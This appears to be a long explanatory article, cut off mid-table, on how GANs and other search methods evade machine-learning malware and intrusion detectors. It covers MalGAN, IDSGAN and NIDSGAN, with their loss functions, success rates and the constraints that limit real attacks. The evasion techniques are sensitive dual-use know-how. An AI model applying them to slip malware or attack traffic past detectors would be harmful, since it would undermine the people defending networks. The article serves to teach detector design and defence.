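# Designing machine-learning security systems whose detectors may be evaded by GANs

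## Learned detectors, evasion and generative adversarial networks

Intrusion detection systems look for attacks in computer or network activity, antivirus products in files, and phishing filters in web pages. Many of these systems now rely on a learned detector, a classifier trained on past examples to label inputs malicious or benign. Learned detectors can catch attacks for which nobody has written a rule, but they also make mistakes that an attacker can search for. One way to search is to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learn by competing with each other, to alter malicious inputs until the detector labels them benign. Designing a system that stays safe despite such attacks takes some machine learning and a lot of ordinary security engineering.

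### Signatures, anomalies and learned detectors

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) watches traffic for signs of attack. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes two long-standing strategies. One is signature detection, in which someone decides in advance what an attack looks like and the system searches for that pattern. For example, Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, describe a system that protects web servers by searching requests for "phf", the name of a program that attackers knew how to exploit. Signatures detect known attacks quickly, but a new attack has no signature until an analyst writes one.

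An anomaly detector models the normal behaviour of a user, machine or network and treats departures from it as suspect. This can expose a new attack or a thief using a stolen password. However, it also flags a lot of unusual but harmless activity, and Axelsson noted that an attacker may gradually teach the system that illegitimate activity is normal.

The learned detectors that most GAN research targets borrow from both strategies. They train on examples of attacks and normal traffic, and learn which combinations of measurements separate the two. According to Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the practical motive for such detectors was that rules written by experts often failed to catch novel intrusions and took analysts too much time to write and apply.

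### From packets to an alert

Suppose malware on an office laptop contacts its operator's server. The laptop opens a connection, sends a short message, receives a longer reply and closes the connection. The packets the two machines exchange make up a network flow. A sensor copies the packets. Software then groups them into the flow and computes a feature vector, the list of numbers that represents the flow from then on. The list might record a duration of 4.2 seconds, 9 packets and 1,100 bytes sent, 7 packets and 3,800 bytes received, and codes for the protocol and port.

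The detector receives only this list, so two flows with different purposes get the same result if they produce the same list. The entries also depend on one another. For example, 1,100 bytes in 9 packets fixes the average packet size at about 122 bytes. Alhajjar and colleagues point out that network features include yes-or-no values, categories and continuous quantities, that many of them correlate, and that an attacker cannot control all of them. An arbitrarily changed list may therefore describe a flow that no machine could send.

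The detector turns the vector *x* into a score *s*(*x*), here between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. To train the detector, engineers supplied many vectors with their correct labels, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, and an algorithm adjusted the detector's internal parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs disagree with the labels. The operator then chooses a threshold *t*, and the system raises an alert whenever *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*. If the laptop's flow scores 0.93 and the threshold is 0.90, an analyst receives an alert, or an automatic response cuts the connection. To get the same message through, the attacker has to lower the score by more than 0.03, even if the flow would still look suspicious to a person.

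### Why the threshold cannot simply come down

At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious inputs that it labels malicious. Its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it labels malicious. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either, so an operator worried about missed attacks might be tempted to lower it a lot.

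The obstacle is that attacks are rare. In a network with 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are malicious, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate would raise 95 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in eleven would be genuine. If an analyst needed five minutes for each, the day's alerts would take about 91 hours to review. If a lower threshold raised the detection rate to 99% and the false positive rate to 1%, the system would catch four more malicious flows a day but raise about 9,000 more false alerts.

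Bayes' theorem gives the general relation. Writing *I* for an intrusion and *A* for an alert, the share of alerts that are genuine is

$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid \neg I)}.$$

When intrusions are rare, *P*(*I*) is tiny and the share of alarms that are genuine depends mainly on the false positive rate, *P*(*A* | ¬*I*). Axelsson calculated this share for a hypothetical small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even with perfect detection, only two thirds of alarms are genuine at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% are genuine at 1 in 1,000. The detection rate matters much less, since cutting it from 100% to 70% at the lower false positive rate reduces the genuine share only from 66% to 58%.

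The number of false alarms people will tolerate is harder to estimate. Axelsson found no experiments on intrusion analysts, so he turned to studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills. He took them to suggest that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. These studies are evidence only by analogy, but they support the same conclusion as the arithmetic about working hours.

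The same arithmetic can make a successful evasion hard to notice. If attackers in the example network alter their traffic so that the detection rate falls from 95% to 5%, the daily total drops from about 1,095 alerts to about 1,005. An analyst could easily attribute the drop to a quiet day. Overall accuracy is no better as a warning, since a detector that never raised an alert would still classify about 99.99% of flows correctly.

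### Evasion and its neighbours

A measured detection rate is an average over previously collected examples. It predicts future performance only if future inputs come from the same distribution. That distribution can change in the ordinary course of business, as when a company installs new software and its normal traffic shifts, but an attacker can also change it deliberately. A detector that misses 5% of attacks in testing has some region of feature space, the set of possible feature vectors, where malicious inputs score below the threshold. An attacker who finds a way into that region can send every attack through it, and the 95% detection rate then no longer predicts how many the detector will catch.

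Evasion means changing a malicious input after the detector has been trained, so that the detector labels it benign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces demonstrations against spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found a more systematic method, which uses the gradient of a model's output. The gradient measures how the score responds to a small change in each feature, so an attacker can use it to find the changes that lower the score fastest. Computing the gradient directly requires knowledge of the model's parameters, though later methods avoid that requirement.

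Poisoning happens earlier than evasion, while the detector is learning. The attacker inserts or relabels training examples, or interferes with the model itself, so that the detector is already flawed when training ends. Axelsson's worry about teaching an anomaly detector to accept bad behaviour is a worry about poisoning. Careful control of training data can stop poisoning, but it does nothing against evasion, in which the attacker leaves the detector as its builders intended.

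In model theft, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, an attacker sends inputs and records the answers to learn about a model that its owner meant to keep private. This does not change the detector's decisions, but it can help the attacker prepare for evasion. The attacker can train a substitute detector to imitate the target, then practise evading the substitute in private.

Evasion at the level of network protocols is older than all the GAN work and exploits a different weakness. A NIDS usually runs on a separate machine from the computers it protects, so it has to infer what they will do with each packet. Ptacek and Newsham showed that this inference can be wrong. If the protected computer discards a packet that the monitor accepts, or accepts one that the monitor discards, the two reconstruct different messages, and the attack may be visible in only one of them. Ptacek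 and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems and found all of them vulnerable. They also observed that a passive monitor "fails open", meaning that if an attacker overloads or crashes it, traffic continues to flow unmonitored.

Ptacek and Newsham used "evasion" for one of these tricks, in which the monitor discards a packet that the protected computer accepts. In machine learning, evasion means that the detector gives an attack the wrong score, even when the monitor has reconstructed the traffic and computed every feature correctly. A learned detector can have both faults because it takes its features from the same packets. Training it to resist altered feature vectors will not fix errors in how the traffic is reconstructed.

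### The ordinary GAN

GANs began outside security. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced them in *Generative Adversarial Nets* to produce new samples resembling a collection of real ones, and tested them on small images of handwritten digits, faces and everyday objects. A GAN has two networks, a generator *G* and a discriminator *D*. The generator turns a list of random numbers *z* into a sample *G*(*z*). The discriminator takes a sample *x* and outputs *D*(*x*), an estimate of the probability that *x* came from the real collection rather than the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

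The two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G\max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

Each 𝔼 denotes an average, the first over real samples and the second over random inputs to the generator. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated samples a probability near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it. The generator can influence only the second term, which falls as the discriminator gives generated samples a higher probability of being real.

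In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the discriminator on a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones, and improving the generator with fresh random numbers. The generator's update uses the gradient passed back through the discriminator, which indicates how to change each number in a generated sample to raise *D*, and uses no real samples directly. Early on, this gradient can be too weak to learn from, because the discriminator rejects crude samples with near certainty and the second term becomes almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead, which has the same end point and gives a stronger gradient at the start.

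They also worked out where the contest ends. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)},$$

where *p*<sub>data</sub> and *p*<sub>g</sub> describe how often a sample like *x* occurs among real and generated samples. Where real samples are twice as common as generated ones, *D*\* is 2/3. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, *D*\* is 1/2 everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than guess. The proof that training reaches this point assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that attains its optimum at every step. Real networks offer no such guarantee. One known failure is that the generator maps many different random inputs to the same output and loses the variety of the real data.

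A GAN's discriminator separates real samples from generated ones, while a learned detector separates malicious samples from benign ones. The GAN objective does not refer to malice, and it does not require a generated sample to work as a program or a network connection.

### GANs in security, and the assumption to design by

Security researchers have put GANs to three uses, and the survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) cites work on each. The first is attack, in which the generator learns to produce inputs that evade a detector. *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025) describes experiments in which GAN-made examples cut detection rates from between 81% and 85% to as low as 7%, although the underlying traffic dated from 2007. The second is making training data, usually because real attack examples are scarce. *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (2026)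 is one such framework.

The third use is as the detector itself, typically by training the GAN on normal traffic and flagging whatever fits the learned model badly as an anomaly. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025), a systematic review, cites several earlier surveys of GAN-based anomaly detection. One reason for caution is that the 2014 theory determines the ideal discriminator's output only for samples that the real data or the generator could produce. A new attack may be outside both groups, in which case the theory doesn't determine the output.

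Results from one use of GANs do not carry over to another. Using a GAN to generate more training examples can improve a detector's accuracy without making the detector hard to evade. A GAN used as a detector is also a learned detector, so attackers may try to fool it too.

The use of GANs to attack detectors matters most to a designer, whose working assumption should be that someone can produce malicious inputs that the detector passes. This assumption is reasonable even if GANs are not the best tool for producing them. Vassilev and colleagues contrast modern cryptography, which often has proofs of security under stated conditions, with machine learning, where the widely used algorithms have no comparable proofs. Most defences are trusted because they have worked in tests so far. A detector can still be useful under this assumption, since it may catch 95 of 100 attacks by people who make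 no effort to avoid it. But the designer of the example network also needs to work out what would limit the damage if all 100 malicious flows scored below the threshold.

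## How a GAN is trained to evade a detector

An attacker usually cannot see the target detector's parameters, so they train a GAN's discriminator to predict the detector's labels instead of whether samples are real. The discriminator then serves as a substitute for the detector, and the generator learns from its gradient which changes to a malicious input will get that input labelled benign.

This favors the generator much more than ordinary GAN training does. An ordinary discriminator learns to reject whatever the generator has just produced. The substitute takes its labels from the target, so when an altered malicious file fools the target, the substitute is trained to call it benign too. Training against the substitute therefore teaches the generator to exploit the target's mistakes, and the target doesn't change in response. Training may end with the target accepting nearly everything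 the generator produces, rather than approaching the balance that Goodfellow and colleagues described, in which the discriminator can only guess.

### Adding features to malware

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) presents MalGAN, a GAN trained to evade a malware detector. Hu and Tan assume that the attacker knows which features the detector uses and can obtain its verdicts, but does not know its learning algorithm or parameters. Each program is represented by 160 binary features, each of which is 1 if the program calls a particular operating-system function and 0 if it does not.

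The generator takes a malware vector **m** and ten random numbers **z**, and outputs a vector **o** of 160 numbers between 0 and 1. Rounding these gives a yes-or-no vector **o**′, and the altered malware is

$$\mathbf{m}'=\mathbf{m}\ \text{OR}\ \mathbf{o}'.$$

Suppose there are only five features, with **m** = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and **o** = (0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6). Then **o**′ = (0, 1, 1, 0, 1) and **m**′ = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1). The attack has added the third and fifth features and removed nothing. Hu and Tan allowed only additions because removing a function can break the malware. For example, malware cannot save files without the function that writes them. The random numbers let the generator produce several versions of the same program.

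Rounding makes training difficult because a slight change in **o** usually leaves **o**′ unchanged, so there is no useful gradient. During training, Hu and Tan therefore replaced **m**′ with the larger of **m** and **o** in each position, which in the example is (1, 1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6). The generator gets no gradient for features the malware already has, but it learns whether to raise or lower the other three numbers.

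The substitute outputs *D*(**x**), its estimate of the probability that program **x** is malicious. (In the ordinary GAN, a high *D* meant that a sample looked real.) Its loss is

$$L_D=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}\in B}[\log(1-D(\mathbf{x}))]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}\in M}[\log D(\mathbf{x})],$$

where *B* and *M* are the programs that the target labelled benign and malicious. These programs are a mixture of altered malware and ordinary benign software, and their true labels play no part. The generator's loss is

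$$L_G=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{m},\mathbf{z}}[\log D(G(\mathbf{m},\mathbf{z}))],$$

where *G*(**m**, **z**) is the altered vector before rounding. If the substitute's estimate for one file falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the logarithm falls from about −0.1 to −2.3, so the generator lowers its loss by making malware look benign to the substitute. In each round of training, the attacker alters a batch of malware, collects the target's verdicts on it and on some benign programs, updates the substitute, and then updates the generator.

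Hu and Tan tested the attack on 180,000 programs from a program-sharing website, about 30% of them malware. They attacked five kinds of detector and a voting ensemble of all five. The table gives the detection rate, in per cent, on programs that neither the GAN nor the detectors had trained on.

| Target detector | Before, shared training data | After | Before, separate training data | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
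| Random forest | 95.38 | 0.19 | 94.95 | 0.80 |
| Decision tree | 93.98 | 0.16 | 91.97 | 2.11 |
| Logistic regression | 92.27 | 0.00 | 91.81 | 0.01 |
| Support vector machine | 93.13 | 0.00 | 92.78 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | 94.89 | 0.00 | 94.40 | 0.00 |
| Vote of all five | 95.64 | 0.00 | 94.45 | 0.00 |

Attackers and antivirus companies both draw on public sources but are unlikely to hold identical collections, so Hu and Tan expected real performance to lie between the shared-data and separate-data cases. Separate data made the attack slightly harder, most noticeably against the decision tree. Combining detectors by majority vote did not help, because an attack that evades most of them also evades the combined detector.

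These rates cover all the malware in the test set, including the 4.6% that the random forest missed before any alteration. Hu and Tan did not report false positive rates, so it is hard to tell how strict the detectors were. The results are from 2017, and the detectors classified a program only by which of 160 functions it called. Hu and Tan also did not penalize the generator for adding features, so it could add as many of the 160 as would help it evade detection.

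For comparison, Hu and Tan tried an earlier gradient method, which adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that seems most likely to change the verdict. They trained a substitute neural network to imitate the random forest and ran the method against the substitute. The random forest still detected 90.96% of the altered test malware. Hu and Tan attributed this to the substitute, which had learned from ordinary programs and imitated the random forest badly on altered ones. Retraining the substitute on altered programs reduced detection to 46.18% for the malware used in training, but only to 90.12% for the test malware.

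MalGAN's generator also learns from a substitute's gradient, so the experiment does not show that GANs are better than gradient methods. It is better evidence for updating the substitute throughout training with the target's classifications of altered malware. The gradient method had also done better in its original setting, where the attacker knew the target's parameters and between 40% and 84% of altered malware evaded detection.

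Later attacks applied GANs to other kinds of input. *Query-Efficient GAN Based Black-Box Attack Against Sequence Based Machine and Deep Learning* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on detectors that examine the order in which a program calls functions. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues designed GAPGAN to attack detectors that read a file's raw bytes. Its generator produces bytes to append to the file.

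### Altering records of network traffic

*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) adapted the approach to network intrusion detection. It used NSL-KDD, a public benchmark derived from a 1999 dataset, which describes each connection with 41 features. Many of these can decrease as well as increase, so a rule that allows only additions does not suit them. Lin and colleagues instead held fixed the features they judged essential to each category of attack. For denial-of-service attacks, which are meant to overwhelm a service, they fixed the basic facts of the connection and the statistics on traffic in the previous two seconds. The generator could change the features describing the connection's content and those summarising the previous 100 connections.

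IDSGAN is a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that Lin and colleagues chose because its training is more stable. Its discriminator gives each record *s* an unbounded score instead of a probability. The two losses are

$$L_D=\mathbb{E}_{s\in B}[D(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\in M}[D(s)],\qquad L_G=\mathbb{E}[D(G(\mathbf{m},\mathbf{z}))],$$

where *B* and *M* again contain the inputs that the target labelled benign and malicious. Lowering *L*<sub>D</sub> pushes scores down for the first group and up for the second, and the generator then looks for changes that give attacks low scores. Because there is no logarithm of a probability, the loss does not flatten out when the discriminator becomes confident. Lin and colleagues also kept every weight in the discriminator between −0.01 and 0.01, since it could otherwise reduce its loss indefinitely by making all its scores larger.

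In tests, seven types of detector caught between 73% and 85% of the denial-of-service records before the attack. Afterwards, none caught more than 1.56%.

Lin and colleagues reported similar success with two other categories of attack, in which an intruder tries to gain access from outside or take over an administrator's privileges. But the detectors had originally caught only between 0.6% and 12.7% of these records. The support vector machine's detection rate, for example, fell from 0.68% to zero. Because Lin and colleagues measured the proportional fall in detection, this counts as 100%, although more than 99% of the records were already getting through.

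The denial-of-service result is more informative, but it depends on which features Lin and colleagues judged an attacker could change. The attack was much weaker when they held more features fixed. They also changed only the records and never turned the altered records back into traffic.

### What the attacker has to know

In MalGAN and IDSGAN a single network is both discriminator and substitute. Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, separated the two jobs. NIDSGAN's discriminator judges whether an altered flow resembles real attack traffic, much as in an ordinary GAN. When the attacker lacks access to the target, a separate substitute imitates its verdicts. The generator's loss combines three aims:

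$$L_G=L_{\text{adversarial}}+0.1\,L_{\text{realism}}+0.2\,L_{\text{change}}.$$

The first term falls as the detector comes closer to labelling the flow benign, the second rewards resemblance to real attacks, and the third penalises changes above a set size. The generator must also leave some features unchanged, depending on the protocol and type of attack, and keep the others within the range observed for that attack.

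Zolbayar and colleagues attacked three neural-network detectors trained on NSL-KDD and on CICIDS-2017, a newer collection of simulated traffic. They considered three levels of attacker knowledge:

- In the white-box setting, the attacker had the target's training data, and the average attack success rate was 99%.
- In the black-box setting, the attacker had up to 10,000 other flows labelled by the target, and the average was 85%.
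- In the restricted black-box setting, the attacker started with at most 740 labelled flows, and the average was 70%.

Success here means the target's label changed from malicious to benign, so these figures, unlike MalGAN's, exclude attacks that the target missed from the start.

Success rates differed widely between the datasets, which the averages don't show. On CICIDS-2017, 140 labelled flows were enough for a success rate of at least 90% against every target. On NSL-KDD, the same number gave only 19% to 27%, and it took all 10,000 to reach 85% to 96%. An attacker short of labelled flows could do better by submitting altered flows to the target and adding them, labelled with its verdicts, to the substitute's training data. With 560 labelled flows to start, this raised the success rate against one NSL-KDD detector from 41% to 63%.

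Zolbayar and colleagues also tested IDSGAN under their own rules about which changes were valid. Without the rules, IDSGAN and NIDSGAN both always succeeded. Under the rules, IDSGAN's success rate dropped to 19%, while NIDSGAN's was 96% with about 60,000 training records and 75% with 740. NIDSGAN had an advantage because its designers had written the rules and built them into its training. Even so, the drop suggests that much of IDSGAN's original success came from changes that real traffic might not allow. NIDSGAN's results don't show that it would work on a real network either, because it also produces only feature vectors, and Zolbayar and colleagues left sending the altered flows over a network to future work.

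An attacker can also train a GAN without consulting the target at all. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Gibert, Planes and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator trained to make malware resemble benign programs in feature space. The discriminator gives each sample a "benignness" score, according to *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026). This design is closer to the ordinary GAN, with benign software as the real data. Gibert and colleagues applied the method to the frequencies of byte values in a file, the functions a program calls and the text strings it contains, and found that it performed on par with MalGAN.

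This kind of attack relies on the target having learned roughly the same criteria for benign software as the attacker's discriminator, which seems plausible when both have trained on similar programs. Limiting how many verdicts an outsider can request does not help the defender stop it.

### Other ways to search

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature* (2025), a review of attacks on data arranged as lists of features, reports that most GAN-based methods still do worse than the best gradient or search methods. The review found only one recent study that directly compared several generative designs, and many papers on learned attacks did not compare their methods with one another's. The ranking is therefore tentative, but it gives no reason to treat GANs as the strongest attack.

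A genetic algorithm creates several versions of a file, keeps and combines those that score best against the detector, and repeats the process, all without a generator. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) describes an attack of this kind that adds material copied from benign programs. The attack evaded a detector based on decision trees after between 10 and 500 queries per file, compared with tens of thousands for typical black-box attacks, but added an average of 700 KB to each file.

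In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries sequences of edits to a file and receives a reward when the detector passes the result. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reviews several such tools. An early one evaded its target with 10% to 24% of files, only about two percentage points better than random edits. A later one, MalwareTotal, reportedly evaded EMBER, a detector widely used in research, 98.67% of the time, compared with 74.26% for a genetic attack in the same tests. MalwareTotal does not use a GAN, but its success rate is close to the headline rates in the early GAN papers.

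Košťál and Jureček then ran five tools on the same two malware collections. One of them, Pesidious, uses a GAN to create lists of imported functions and new file sections, and reinforcement learning to decide which edits to make. For 98.4% of the files that EMBER had detected in one collection, and 92.2% in the other, at least one tool produced a version that evaded EMBER. However, EMBER was a fairly weak detector, and had detected only 42% of the unaltered malware in the first collection. Its 2024 successor detected 97.6%, and the tools evaded it much less often.

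Pesidious also sometimes returned the same output for many different files. This looks like the loss of variety that can occur in ordinary GANs, although Košťál and Jureček did not trace the cause. In the first collection, EMBER flagged 3,001 altered files whose originals it had passed, and Pesidious had produced nearly all of them. The experiment suggests that the choice of detector can matter more than the choice of attack, but it was not meant to rank the tools, and Košťál and Jureček did not check that the altered programs still worked.

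Generative models other than GANs can also be trained to evade a detector. *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova et al., 2026) uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input into a short code and learns to generate outputs from such codes. The autoencoder scores every function that a malicious program does not yet import, and the attack adds the highest-scoring ones. As in MalGAN, a neural network stands in for the target detector during training, but the autoencoder is not trained against a discriminator.

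The target detector initially detected 87.5% of the malware. Adding 20 imports chosen by the model reduced this to 30%, and adding 50 reduced it to 5%. The results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 imports. Adding random imports had almost no effect, but adding the 20 most common imports in a chosen category of benign software, which doesn't require training a generator, reduced detection to 69%.

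Language models are harder to include in the comparison because many of the studies have a different aim. Rullo describes systems that use them to rewrite malware into new variants, and classes these systems as non-adversarial because they are not designed to evade a particular detector. *Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors* does aim to evade a particular detector, by treating a program as a sequence of bytes and training a language model, MalGPT, to produce an evasive version with a single query to the target. In *When GANs meet LLMs*, Dondapati, Gurram and Botacin use a GAN to choose the changes to the features and a language model to write code that makes them. An attacker could also run an automated search by showing a language model the detector's verdict after each attempt and asking it to try again.

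### Planning for GANs or for any search

GANs appeal to attackers mainly because they can be reused. Genetic and gradient searches normally start again with each file, whereas a trained generator alters a new file in a single quick calculation, with no further queries to the detector. This would suit an attacker with thousands of files to disguise. Different random numbers can also give different versions of the same file, so a defender who blocks one version may soon encounter another.

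Training can require many queries to the target, however. In the experiment with shared data, MalGAN trained on about 108,000 programs, of which roughly 32,000 were malware. On each pass through the data, the target had to label a newly altered version of every malicious program. The random forest's detection rate approached zero after about 40 passes, which implies about 1.3 million verdicts on altered malware alone. With that many queries, the genetic attack could have processed about 2,600 files at 500 queries per file. The comparison is rough, since the targets differed and Hu and Tan were not trying to limit queries. NIDSGAN needed far fewer labelled examples and trained in at most an hour and a half.

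A trained variational autoencoder can be applied to new files with as little computation as a trained GAN, and the training of a reinforcement-learning agent or a language model also carries over from one file to the next. If a defence relied on detecting some peculiarity of GAN output, attackers could still use any of these models, or search methods that train no model at all.

It is therefore safer to plan for any automated search and to concentrate on what the attacker can change. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020), a survey, concluded that whether evasion succeeds depends largely on how freely the attacker can manipulate the input. In the office network described earlier, the malware's operator controls both ends of the suspicious connection and can pad messages, delay packets or keep the connection open longer. This gives the operator some control over the duration,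 packet counts and byte counts in the feature vector. If some combination of those values scores below the threshold, the designer should expect an attacker to find it, with or without a GAN.

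## When a changed feature vector corresponds to a working attack

The operator of the office malware can partly control the feature vector but cannot set every entry independently. Unless its designers prevent it, a generator can change each entry freely, and may find a vector that scores below the threshold but that no real connection could produce. The high success rates of the early GAN attacks are worrying only to the extent that attackers can turn the generated vectors into real traffic or working programs.

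### From a vector back to packets or a program

Real objects such as packets, programs and documents make up problem space, and the feature vectors that software extracts from them belong to feature space. If *r* is a real object and φ is the extraction step, the detector receives φ(*r*). An attacker who has found an evasive vector **x**′ must then build an object *r*′ for which φ(*r*′) = **x**′. This is the inverse feature-mapping problem, and *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets it out formally.

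Turning a changed feature vector back into a real input is easy for a digital photograph, because changing the pixel values changes the picture, but it is much harder for a program. A list of the functions a program calls leaves out most of the program, so many programs share the same list, and some lists may not match any working program. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, therefore distinguish an evasive feature vector from an evasive piece of malware. They note that even if an attacker manages to build a program from an evasive vector, the detector may still flag it.

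Network features pose a similar problem because many of them depend on each other. Suppose a generator raises the office laptop's mean packet size from 122 bytes to 300 but leaves the packet count at 9 and the total at 1,100 bytes. Nine packets averaging 300 bytes contain 2,700 bytes, so no flow can match the new vector. The operator could reach a mean of 300 by padding the packets with 1,600 extra bytes, but this changes the byte total. Sending the original 1,100 bytes in 4 packets gives a mean of 275, but changes the packet count. The impossible vector might score 0.60 and the padded flow 0.91, in which case the real attack would still raise an alert at the threshold of 0.90.

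Some cruder errors produce impossible feature values. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) warns that simple changes to flow features can produce negative byte counts or fractions of a packet. A systematic review, *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), describes a standard gradient attack that adds 0.1 to features that can only be 0 or 1.

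Researchers can avoid the worst of these errors by changing only a few basic features and recalculating the rest. The attack in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) changes five: the number of packets and bytes in each direction, and the duration. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) applies a stricter rule that lets attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim replies. This left 42 features open to change. The office malware is an easier case for the attacker, who controls both ends of the connection.

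Passing these checks does not show that a vector corresponds to a working attack. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, did not check their altered flow records against network protocol rules, so they treat their successes as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as proof that an attacker could send the traffic.

### Four constraints on a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues group the requirements for a real attack into four constraints:

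- The attacker needs available transformations, meaning changes that they can make to the object automatically. For example, they may be able to add code to a program but not safely remove any.
- The altered object must preserve the function that matters to the attacker. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this as passing a chosen set of tests.
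- The object must be plausible to a person who inspects it. This is hard to check automatically.
- The changes must be robust to preprocessing, meaning that they survive any filtering or clean-up that happens before the detector runs. Program analysis might remove code that never executes, for instance.

MalGAN's rule that the generator may only add functions deals with the first constraint and part of the second, but not the fourth. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier Android attack for the same weakness. It added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, but a defender could find and remove permissions that the app never used.

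How plausible a change must look depends on whether a person is watching and can react in time. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* that a change large enough to fool an intrusion detector in a factory may be obvious to the person at the control panel. In a power grid, however, events can move too fast for a person to react.

Meeting the constraints usually changes some features that the attacker had no wish to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If *T* is the sequence of changes to the real object, the detector receives

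$$\varphi(T(r))=\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}+\boldsymbol{\eta},$$

where **x** is the original vector, **δ** is the change the attacker wanted and **η** contains the side effects.

Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature of an app and labels the app malicious if the total is above zero. A malicious app scores 1.0. The attacker knows of several screens, common in benign apps, that would each lower the score by 0.6, so adding two should bring it to −0.2. But the code for each screen also needs a supporting component that raises the score by 0.2. Each screen then lowers the score by only 0.4, and two leave it at 0.2, so the attacker has to add a third.

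Side effects can also help the attacker by chance, unless the attacker has already found the lowest score that the feature-space rules allow. In that case, building the real object cannot lower the score further.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a real attack can exist only if some evasive vector obeys the feature-space rules for real objects. A test in feature space could therefore rule out a real attack, but only if its rules permit everything the attacker can do and its search misses no evasive vector. Finding an evasive vector guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can produce every vector the rules allow, which is roughly true of images and rarely true of software.

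### Android malware that met the constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues tested whether these constraints make evasion impractical, using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly 10% of them malware. They attacked DREBIN, a linear detector that records which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features.

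The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues did not use a GAN and assumed full knowledge of the detector. It copied pieces of code from benign apps into the malware, along with whatever each piece needed to be valid. The attack extracted the pieces in advance so that it could estimate their side effects before choosing among them. The added code never ran, so it did not interfere with the malware, and the attack hid this from analysis that removes dead code. The researchers also limited the number of permissions each piece could add, and installed and started the altered apps on an emulated phone.

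Before the attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. Every detected app that the attack managed to rebuild then evaded the detector that had caught it. This excludes apps on which the underlying code-analysis tool failed. Adding the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes.

Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, but the apps that evaded it had overall statistics similar to those of the apps that evaded DREBIN, and the vast majority were within the normal range for benign apps. The hardening also made the detector worse at catching unaltered malware. Sec-SVM missed 31% of it, compared with 10% for DREBIN.

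The result shows that feature-space studies can exaggerate the danger by counting vectors that no app could have, or understate it by capping the number of changed features when a real attacker can ignore the cap. The earlier Android attack that added permissions, for example, changed at most 20 features. A designer therefore shouldn't rely on the difficulty of building real malware to protect a weak detector.

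Starting an app on an emulator does not test all of the malware's functions, although the design of the attack gives good reason to expect that they still work. Both detectors examined apps without running them, so the study's results do not cover detectors that monitor what an app does while it runs.

### IDSGAN with fewer features to change

IDSGAN shows how much detection can depend on which features the generator may change. In a second experiment on denial-of-service records, Lin and colleagues fixed the features they considered essential to the attack and 12 others, about half of those the generator had been free to change. The table gives the percentage of records that each detector caught.

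| Target detector | Unaltered records | Only essential features fixed | 12 more features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 77.22 | 0.92 | 70.97 |
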